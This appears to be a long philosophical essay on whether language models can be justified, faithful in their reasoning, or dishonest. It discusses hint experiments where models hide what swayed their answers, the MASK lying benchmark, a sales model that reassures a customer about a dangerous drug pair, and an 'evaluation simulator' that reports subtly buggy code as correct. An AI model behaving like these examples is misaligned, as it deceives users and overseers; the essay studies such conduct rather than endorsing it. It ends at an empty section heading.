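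It makes more sense to group answers by how the model produces them, which we can partly discover by changing the question. Azithromycin is a related antibiotic that hardly affects the enzyme. If the model gives the same warning about azithromycin, it may be relying on something like "antibiotics and simvastatin don't mix". Its warning about clarithromycin would then be true but come from a process that also produces many false warnings. A model that distinguishes the two antibiotics, and does equally well with other pairs of drugs, has a much better claim to justification.

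A reliabilist should count training as well as the production of the answer, because training put the information into the weights. Suppose training stores the correct fact for 95% of common drug pairs, and the model reproduces what it has stored 98% of the time. If it never gets a right answer by misreporting a false fact, it will be right about 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98). Goldman similarly required only that human memory be reliable when the beliefs that go into it are true, because memory can't turn false beliefs into true ones.

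A language model's success rate is the same whether or not it could have answered otherwise in the strict sense. Randomness doesn't help either, because when the highest-scoring answer is correct, sampling can only make the process less reliable.

### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 answers about drug pairs, each with 90% confidence. If about 180 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 130 are, it is overconfident.

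Some evidence suggests that models can be well calibrated. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues, who showed that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a multiple-choice test before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and less closely afterwards. These results concern older models, so we can't infer from them how far to trust a current model's confidence about drugs. But they suggest that a reliabilist can't assume a model stays calibrated when its developers train it further.

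*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a calibrated probability might serve as a model's justification. Calibration alone seems too weak. If half the drug pairs on a list interact, a model that gave every pair a 50% chance of interacting would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a patient. A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about rare drugs and underconfident about common ones. For the clarithromycin warning, the reliabilist needs to know how often the model is right when it is this confident about this sort of question.

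A good answer to that would give the user a reason to trust the warning, but it wouldn't show whether the model has a reason of its own, which is what evidentialists want to know.

### What is the model's evidence?

According to Feldman and Conee's evidentialism, a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. This view is easiest to apply to a model that can search for documents. If the search program finds a manufacturer's leaflet and adds it to the prompt, the model has the leaflet as evidence, much as a juror has an expert's testimony.

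Without a leaflet, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Fierro and colleagues mention training data as another possible source of justification, but the model can't normally consult that data when it answers. A pharmacist who has completely forgotten a lecture no longer has it as evidence, even if it is the reason she knows about the enzyme. The weights aren't a good source of justification either. They help cause the warning, but so do the connections between a pharmacist's brain cells, and nobody would count those as her evidence.

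A better candidate is a state that the weights produce while the model processes the question. If such a state represents the fact that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme, and the model uses it to produce the warning, it plays the same role as a fact the pharmacist remembers. But the remembered fact needs support too. Some evidentialists say that seeming to remember something is itself evidence for it, so the pharmacist can rely on her memory even if she has forgotten where she learned the fact. If "seeming" requires conscious experience, we would have to show that the model is conscious before we could say it has this evidence. If "seeming" requires only stored information that the model can use in reasoning, the model may have this evidence.

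Retrieved text doesn't automatically override what a model has stored. Suppose the search returns a forged leaflet that lists the two drugs as safe to take together. If the model has stored a lot about the enzyme and about patients who were harmed, its total evidence may still support the warning. If it has stored nothing relevant and has no sign that the leaflet is forged, an evidentialist should say that the model would be justified in believing the leaflet, even though this could be dangerous.

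These verdicts don't depend on whether the model was free to believe otherwise. A model that could not have ignored a genuine leaflet is no less justified than the person in Feldman and Conee's example who can't help believing that the lights are on.

### Could the model have neglected a duty?

The duty-based view of justification makes freedom relevant. If intellectual duties require the ability to believe otherwise, a deterministic model has no such duties. But if they require only the ability to fulfill them, the model had that ability, since it gave the right warning.

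But ability alone doesn't give the model a duty. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* separates complying with a norm from having a commitment to it. Something that complies without the commitment deserves no praise, and an agent that has the commitment but violates the norm is, at first sight, blameworthy. The paper argues that "meta-reflection", a capacity it explains using a theory of how agents reason with limited resources, is necessary and sufficient for such commitments.

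We might look for the beginnings of this capacity in how a model decides whether to check its answer. A model that searched for a leaflet when it was unsure about a dangerous combination of drugs, but not when someone asked for a synonym, would be using its resources well. But it might only have learned to search when asked about drugs. To show more than that, it would have to check when its own reasoning was weak, even on topics that rarely need checking.

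If the model has no duties, it is sensible to conclude that the duty-based view cannot determine whether its warning is justified. If the warning were justified merely because the model violated no duty, a false warning or a random one would be justified too, just as the belief of the juror with the lesion seemed to be. Alston would take this limit of the view as another reason not to explain justification in terms of duty.

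### Does the model know why it is right?

Hila accepts that language models come close to reliabilist justification but denies that they have the internalist kind. On Hila's version of internalism, a belief is justified only if reasons support it and the believer has access to those reasons. For example, someone who follows a proof of Pythagoras's theorem understands why the theorem is true, while an engineer may rely on it just because it has always worked.

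Hila uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's terms for this contrast. "Animal knowledge" comes from reliable processes, while "reflective knowledge" also requires justification for the methods of reasoning themselves. Hila thinks models have something like animal knowledge. They pass on information that people have already justified, but they don't know why it is well founded. Hila therefore fears that people's own beliefs will become less well justified if they accept correct answers without trying to understand them.

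Woodruff and Hewitt (2026), in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, similarly argue that models' outputs don't amount to knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. They still think models can help people build knowledge by recognising patterns and suggesting hypotheses, as long as people keep reflective control.

Refusing to revise a belief isn't a virtue in itself, since the juror with the lesion would never revise hers. If one model drops its warning under pressure, while another keeps the warning under pressure but withdraws it after reading a credible correction, only the first clearly fails the condition about revision.

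Hila argues that models lack reflective knowledge because they have no access to "ground truth" and can't represent to themselves how they learned what they know. On Hila's account, they lack that access because people control the samples they learn from and because they can't evaluate evidence. The point about samples is fair when a model answers the drug question from memory, but most pharmacists haven't observed the interaction either. The point applies less well to a system that writes a program, runs it and gets a failed test result, since that result comes from running the program and not from text that people selected.

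Hila also cites "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false or meaningless, as evidence of these shortcomings. But people make mistakes even when they understand their reasons, and hallucinations are more direct evidence of unreliability. They therefore count against the reliabilist kind of justification, which Hila is more willing to grant.

The reflective view faces a harder question about how much human belief would meet its standard. Hila recognises that nobody can work through the reasons for everything they believe. People who drive over a bridge trust the engineers, and the engineers trust equations that other people proved. A patient who accepts her pharmacist's warning may know nothing about enzymes, yet her belief is surely justified.

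Hila answers that people who lack the reasons themselves must still evaluate their sources. This requirement is reasonable, and the patient may meet it by choosing a qualified pharmacist over a stranger on a forum. But a model might also give more weight to a manufacturer's leaflet than to an anonymous post, and do so for new sources as well as familiar ones. If choosing sources this way is enough for the patient, Hila needs to explain what else the model would have to do, and if it isn't, many patients will also fail to meet the requirement.

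Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, object to the question itself. They hold that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so attributing human-like knowledge to them is a category mistake. They acknowledge that, under reliabilism, animals and machines could have knowledge. But their argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a system can have beliefs because of what it represents and how it uses those representations. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* takes a middle position, arguing that models can have a form of knowledge that may not qualify as justified true belief.

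Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that current language models do not know things, 11% said that they do, and about a third took neither side. The sample was small and the survey dates from 2024, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The survey also asked about knowledge rather than justification. A philosopher might deny that models know things because she thinks they have no beliefs, without having any view about reliability or evidence.

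### Is the stated reason the real one?

A good reason can justify the warning only if the model's belief is based on that reason. The model may write a good explanation about enzymes even when something else produced its answer, just as the prejudiced juror could have cited the fingerprint.

Imagine two models that give the same warning and the same explanation. In the first, an internal representation of the effect on the enzyme leads to the warning. The second has learned to write a warning whenever a user sounds worried, and then adds whatever explanation fits. If we replace clarithromycin with azithromycin in the user's message and keep the worried tone, the first model should drop the warning and the second should repeat it. The second model's explanation supports the original warning but isn't the basis for it.

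Philosophers often say that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed because a reason can cause a belief by accident. Suppose the word "enzyme" makes a model write "dangerous", whatever the sentence says about the enzyme. The information in the sentence would then help to cause the warning without being the model's reason for it. To rule this out, we could keep the word but change the sentence to say that the antibiotic does not affect the enzyme. A warning based on the information should then disappear.

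Some philosophers add that the believer must regard the reason as supporting her belief. This is harder to test. We can ask the model whether the enzyme matters, but we would then need to know what its reply is based on.

Reasoning models make it easier to study basing because researchers can read and alter their intermediate steps, which may or may not influence the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues truncated or paraphrased Claude models' written reasoning, or inserted mistakes into it, and then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious mistake into a step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The experiments showed that the reasoning influenced answers much more on some tasks than on others.

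### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. To test this, they can add a known influence to the prompt. Suppose we ask a model which of four antibiotics is most dangerous to take with simvastatin, and it chooses clarithromycin. We ask again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is amoxicillin. If the model now chooses amoxicillin, the professor's opinion probably changed its answer, and we can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

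Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a well-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was no sign of candour. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

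Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, some on general academic subjects and others on graduate-level science. It answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, always pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave a different answer from before and the new answer was the one in the hint. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. (The sixth only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.)

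Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. Young also used a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

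| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

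The difference is probably large for the professor because the second method counts any mention of him. A model might write, "The professor says amoxicillin, but let me work it out", and then reach his answer by a dubious argument. This response mentions the hint without disclosing that the model relied on it. In a companion study, Young found that different methods of judging these cases agreed little more than they would by chance.

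These disagreements make it risky to quote a single rate for any model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Young ran each question only once without a hint. Since answers can vary even at temperature 0, some of the hints' apparent influence may have been chance, and we can't fault a model for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. But chance is unlikely to explain why models acknowledged some kinds of hint so much more often than others.

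Young also compared the models' intermediate reasoning with their final answers. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The word search can't establish that, because a model may mention a hint only to reject it, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a user who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

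*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if we distinguish what prompted a line of reasoning from what supports its conclusion. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider amoxicillin more closely, and the considerations it then writes down might produce its answer. The reasoning would omit part of what caused the answer without inventing a basis for it. But if the model would have argued just as confidently for whichever antibiotic the professor named, its argument did very little to determine the conclusion.

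### What unfaithful reasoning means for justification

An unfaithful explanation doesn't by itself show that a belief is unjustified. A pharmacology professor's opinion is evidence about drugs, and a person who knew less than the professor could reasonably rely on it. If a model relied on that opinion but wrote only about enzymes, its belief might rest on good evidence even though its explanation misidentified that evidence. In the experiments, the hinted answer was always wrong, but a false belief can still be justified if its source seemed trustworthy.

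The worried user's case is different, because her tone is no evidence about enzymes. If the model warned her because of her tone, an evidentialist would call its belief unjustified, however good its explanation. A reliabilist would agree if warnings produced this way were often false. On both views, justification depends on what the belief actually rests on. The false explanation matters because it hides a bad basis from the user, who may think she has checked the model's reasons when she has checked only an argument the model didn't use.

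The damage seems greater on Hila's view, because reflective knowledge requires access to the basis of one's belief. But people too often misreport the basis of their beliefs. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When asked for their reasons, shoppers did not mention the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Psychologists call sincere but false accounts of one's own reasons confabulation.

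If one confabulated explanation showed that a person had no reflective knowledge, few people would have any. A defender of the reflective view can distinguish understanding why something is true from knowing what caused one to believe it. Someone who follows the proof of Pythagoras's theorem understands why it is true, even if she first believed it because a teacher told her. Similarly, a model that can explain how the enzyme works and correctly infer what would happen with a different antibiotic shows at least some of the abilities we associate with understanding, even if its account of how it reached the first answer is unreliable.

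She can also come to base her belief on the proof later. A pharmacist might learn the clarithromycin warning by rote and only afterwards learn about the enzyme. If good evidence that the antibiotic doesn't affect the enzyme would now make the pharmacist doubt the warning, the enzyme has become part of her basis for it. We can test the model the same way in a single conversation by giving it a credible report that the antibiotic doesn't affect the enzyme. If it repeats the warning with equal confidence and offers no other support, we have good reason to think that the warning was never based on the enzyme.

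## Can a deterministic language model be dishonest?

The shoppers who denied that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced their choice were wrong about their reasons, but they weren't lying. A language model that misreports how it reached an answer may be making the same sort of mistake. Calling the model dishonest goes further, because dishonesty involves saying something other than what one believes.

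Suppose an online pharmacy uses a language model as its sales assistant. When asked a neutral question about clarithromycin and simvastatin, the model answers that taking them together is dangerous. The pharmacy then instructs it to avoid losing sales. A customer with both drugs in her basket asks whether she can take them together, and the model answers yes. If the software is deterministic, the model will always give this reply to exactly this input. Has it lied to her, and does that depend on whether it could have answered differently?

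### Lying, deceiving and bullshitting

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard definition of lying from the philosopher James Mahon: a person lies when she makes a statement she believes to be false and intends someone to accept it as true. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* starts from Mahon's account of deceiving, which is intentionally giving someone a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

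A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but an attempt to deceive must succeed to count as deception. People can also deceive without lying. For example, the pharmacy could show the customer genuine praise for each drug from patients who never took the two together. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) points out that a deceiver need not say anything false, and discusses definitions of deception that include keeping someone in a false belief as well as causing a new one.

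Harry Frankfurt, who devised the examples about idle brain devices, also distinguished bullshitting from lying in a well-known essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who makes up dates to impress an examiner is bullshitting, even if some of the dates turn out to be right.

| | Belief | Assertion | Intention | Result |
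|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The speaker believes the statement is false | Required | To get someone to accept the statement | None required |
| Deceiving | The deceiver believes the other person's new belief is false | Not required | To cause that belief | The other person has the false belief |
| Bullshitting | The speaker is indifferent to whether the statement is true | Usual | Perhaps to hide the indifference | None required |

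None of these definitions mentions the ability to do otherwise. A compulsive liar who tells his wife he was at work when he was at the races has lied to her, even if he couldn't have stopped himself. His compulsion might reduce the blame he deserves, but it doesn't make his statement honest.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines AI "lies" without reference to intention, as false statements that some process has strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This definition is useful for regulators, who could apply it without settling what a model intends. But it covers much of what Frankfurt would call bullshit, so we can't use it to decide whether the pharmacy's model lied in the ordinary sense.

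### Does intention require the ability to do otherwise?

Lying and deceiving both require intention, and perhaps nobody can intend to mislead a customer unless she could have been honest instead. Whether this is true depends on what intention involves. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

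In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He foresaw the damage to Alice's car but did not intend it, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal definition uses a causal diagram of the agent's situation. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do given what it observes, and utility is a number that measures how well things go for the agent. The agent intends a set of outcomes if

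expected utility of its actual policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative policy, with those outcomes held fixed,

where "held fixed" means that the outcomes stay as they would be under the actual policy. The set must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as the damage to Alice's car.

Ward and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic. If an agent behaves randomly, they treat its random seed as another input. Once the policy and all the background conditions are fixed, everything in the diagram has only one possible value. Their definition therefore applies to fully determined agents.

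But the alternative policy has to come from a "reference set" of policies that the agent "could have followed instead". If the set contained only the actual policy, the inequality would hold without fixing any outcomes, and the agent would intend nothing. So intention does seem to require alternatives of some kind.

The calculation compares two policies, which is possible even if the agent's complete state allowed only one of them. An earlier version of the definition in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) refers to "alternative decisions under consideration", which fits a deterministic agent better. Suppose a device in Bob's brain never acted, but would have made him start the fire if he had begun to change his mind. He couldn't have avoided starting the fire, but he considered not doing it and preferred the money, and he clearly still intended to get it. A deterministic program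 can consider options in a similar sense, by scoring how well each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest score.

### A determined agent that deceives

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a war game that shows how this works. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller.

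The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It gets 1 more point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The best policy for the signaller is always to defend. Since a defender is strong 90% of the time, the opponent does best to attack only when the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then faces these options:

| What a weak signaller does | What the opponent does | Signaller's points |
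|---|---|---|
| Defends | Doesn't attack | 2 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 1 |
| Retreats, if we guarantee that there will be no attack | Doesn't attack | 3 |

The signaller's actual policy earns 3 points when it is strong and 2 when it is weak, for an average of 2.9 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2). The honest policy, which is to retreat when weak, averages 2.8. But if we guarantee that the opponent won't attack a weak signaller, the honest policy averages 3, more than the actual policy. So by the definition of intention, the weak signaller defends in order to prevent an attack.

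Sahbane and colleagues say that an agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the agent itself does not believe it. On their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The opponent holds back as though it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, which the signaller does not believe. The case meets all the conditions for deception, even though a program that follows this policy will defend every time it plays.

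The example also shows a problem with defining belief by behaviour. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so on this definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. But Mahon's deceiver has to believe that the claim is false. One program might defend without checking its type, which would make it more like Frankfurt's bullshitter. Another might register that it is weak, calculate that defending earns 2 points and retreating only 1, and defend. The second program is a much better candidate for a deceiver in Mahon's sense, but we can't tell the two apart by watching them play.

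### How could we test a language model's intentions?

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that we can test without knowing an agent's utilities. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

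In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. This suggests that GPT-4 was responding to the outcome and not just to the mention of a fruit.

A third test is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the test's criterion, GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might not have identified the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive.

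We could test the pharmacy's model by telling it that the customer's order has already shipped and she can't return it. If the model then warned her about the drugs, it probably reassured her earlier to keep the sale. Ward and colleagues hold that an agent that intends an end also intends the steps by which it achieves that end. So if the model needed her to believe the drugs were safe to keep the sale, it also intended her to believe that. We should also try adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the parcel. If the model changes its answer then too, the warning may not be evidence of any intention.

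Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test gives the same results as their original definition for agents that always adapt optimally and change their behaviour only when they gain by it. They acknowledge it is unclear how closely language models meet this condition.

### Honesty and accuracy

A person who believes the two drugs are safe together, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If the pharmacy's model had stored false information about clarithromycin, its answer would be just as dangerous to the customer, but it wouldn't be a lie. A speaker can also be accurate but dishonest, if she says something she believes is false and it turns out to be true.

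Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truth than of honesty. We can check whether a statement is true without working out what a model believes, and a standard of honesty would leave a loophole. If developers reward a model for saying convenient falsehoods and also check that it says what it believes, the rewards favor a model that believes the falsehoods. Thormann gives a similar example, in which a model trained to please its users comes to represent every idea they have as brilliant, so it is being honest when it flatters them.

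Tests of accuracy can't replace tests of honesty. A new model may answer more questions correctly than an old one because it knows more, but it might still lie to a customer about a drug's safety to make a sale.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues built MASK, a set of about 1,500 test cases, to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each case concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

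1. The model answers a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false. It also answers neutral questions about the same fact.
2. Another language model reads the answers and records what each of them claims.
3. A program compares the claims. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie.

The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers don't agree, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count its answer under pressure as a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either. They measure what they call accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth.

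*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some cases push the model to deny a well-known fact or a fact disclosed privately in its instructions. Others prompt it to make up statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. The rest test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in their main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models that didn't lie often avoided the question. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models people use now. The figures also come from cases designed to elicit lies, not from ordinary conversations.

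Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean a perfect match) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Instructing models to be honest helped only somewhat, raising the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, by 12.2%.

### Does MASK detect lies?

Lying requires contradicting one's belief and also intending someone to accept what one says, but MASK doesn't test for this intention. Ren and colleagues tried to build it into the cases by using realistic situations in which the answer could plausibly mislead someone. This shows that the answer could deceive people, but a model might write a false press release as a novelist writes a villain's speech, without intending anyone to believe it. We could check for the intention by adding Ward and colleagues' test to such cases, telling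 the model that readers will believe the falsehood whatever it writes and seeing whether it then tells the truth.

After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside its assigned role, whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's classification 83.6% of the time. This suggests that MASK identifies false statements that the model can recognise as false. But anyone who knew the facts could tell that the answer was false by reading it, so the model's later admission doesn't show that it was aware of the falsehood when writing the answer.

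Random sampling can also produce a contradiction by picking a false answer over a more probable true one. Unlike such an error, a lie should recur under most random seeds, so in this respect a model's predictability strengthens the charge of dishonesty.

### Why rewarding true answers may not produce an honest model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding a model for true answers can fail to make it honest, even if every reward during training is correct. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Rewarding truth looks promising because truthful and honest answers coincide for a capable enough model with enough information, whose best guess is always right.

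The difficulty is that someone or something has to judge which answers are true. Suppose an engineer trains a model to report whether pieces of code work. An honest model reports what it believes about the code. Another model, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer would conclude and reports that instead.

| Piece of code | In training? | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
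|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Has an obvious bug | Yes | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find | No | "Faulty" | "Correct" |

Both models get the maximum reward in training, so a training method that selects only for performance may produce the simulator, and nobody will notice until the model is given code that the engineer can't judge. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the simulator scores higher than the honest model. Friedl and colleagues prove that every model that does as well as possible on such training will be a simulator.

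The theorem shows that when the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the rewards don't guarantee an honest model. It doesn't show that training always produces a dishonest one. Developers might be able to favour honesty in other ways, for example by examining a model's internal states. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world in the same terms, which may not be true of very advanced systems.

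When the simulator calls the subtly faulty code correct, it says what it believes to be false. Whether this is a lie is less clear, because the simulator may be aiming only at the engineer's approval, and the engineer may already have thought the code worked. But if the answer keeps the engineer from looking further, the simulator has at least kept him in a false belief, which counts as deception under some definitions.

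### Can a language model assert anything?

Some philosophers think that a language model can't lie because it can't make assertions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues for this from the respect that speakers owe each other:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goals in the conversation and to act accordingly.
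2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Making assertions requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the claim that models lack discursive respect by arguing that respect in a joint activity has to be mutual. If you take my goals into account and I ignore yours, I am taking advantage of you. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. He thinks we owe them no respect, and concludes that they have none for us.

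One could reply that a model makes "quasi-assertions", which pass on knowledge as assertions do but don't involve real beliefs or intentions. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. He answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, his argument rules it out too. If it doesn't, it passes on knowledge differently, perhaps more as a reliable clock does.

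Almotahari's argument depends heavily on the claim that we owe models no respect. Someone who thinks that models do take their users' goals into account could accept that we owe them a little consideration in conversation. Or she could say that we owe respect only to beings with interests of their own, so a model might show discursive respect without our owing it any. Almotahari needs to rule out both replies.

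In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that no system can learn about causes from statistics alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if people had prayed for rain in the month before. No one can tell from the records alone whether the prayers brought rain or whether droughts led to both. According to Pearl, standard language models learn only statistical patterns like this one, so they can't understand causes.

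Tiehen adds that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, for example that fear makes people flee. If language models don't understand causes, they don't understand what beliefs are, so they can't intend to produce beliefs in anyone. On the account of assertion Tiehen favours, a speaker must intend her listener to form a belief by recognising that very intention, so language models can't assert anything. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argued in 2023 that models can't perform speech acts because they can't form intentions at all. Tiehen leaves that open and denies only that they can form intentions about mental states.

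Tiehen's argument depends on Pearl's claim, which he acknowledges is controversial. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that counts against the claim. It implies that an agent able to adapt well to every change in its environment must have learned how causes work there. No language model adapts perfectly, so the theorem doesn't refute Tiehen. But developers now also train models by letting them act and rewarding the results, as when a model edits a program and sees whether the tests pass. That is closer to running an experiment than to studying records of what happened.

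Even if models can't assert anything, they may still be able to deceive. The weak signaller misled its opponent without using language. If Tiehen is right, a model can't intend to cause a false belief, so it can't deceive in Mahon's sense. But it could still meet Sahbane and colleagues' conditions, which require an intention only about the other party's decision. The pharmacy's model would need only to aim to keep the sale.

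### Bullshit and degrees of deception

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, describes language models better than "lying" or "hallucination" does. They think that a system designed to produce plausible text is indifferent to whether the text is true. They call this "soft bullshit", and reserve "hard bullshit" for speech that is also meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

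MASK doesn't settle whether they are right. A model that gives true answers to neutral questions and false ones under pressure might be lying, or it might be saying whatever suits each prompt. We could test which by also asking the pharmacy's model about azithromycin, which really is much safer with simvastatin. A liar and a bullshitter would both say that either antibiotic is safe. Suppose the customer then asks whether she should read the leaflet. A liar has a reason to discourage her only when the leaflet would expose the lie. If the model steers her away from the clarithromycin leaflet but not the azithromycin one, it is tracking the truth in order to hide it.

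Other philosophers think deception comes in degrees or kinds. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) holds that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this condition differ in five ways: how skilful they are at deceiving, how inclined they are to do it, how they learn, how explicit their deception is and how aware they are of their situation. This is a sensible way to compare models, because a system that deceives often but clumsily calls for different precautions from one that deceives rarely but skilfully.

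Thormann objects that behavioural definitions, including Dung's, don't consistently distinguish deception from error, and that a skilled deceiver might behave exactly like an honest speaker. He proposes to define strategic deception by "generalized" beliefs and desires, which are states that work together to guide behaviour. They must tend to bring about what the system desires if what it believes is true, and changing either must be able to change what it does. In this sense, a thermostat has a very simple belief about the room's temperature and a very simple desire to keep the room at the set temperature, while a table has neither because it can't do anything different.

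Even this flexibility is not the ability to do otherwise that incompatibilists have in mind. The thermostat could have turned the heating off only in the sense that it would have done so in a warmer room. The thermostat is also obviously not a deceiver, so having such states can't be enough for deception. But they are useful as a guide to what researchers should look for inside a model. In the pharmacy's case, researchers could look for a state that represents the danger of the drugs and see whether changing it affects how the model talks about the leaflet.

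### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

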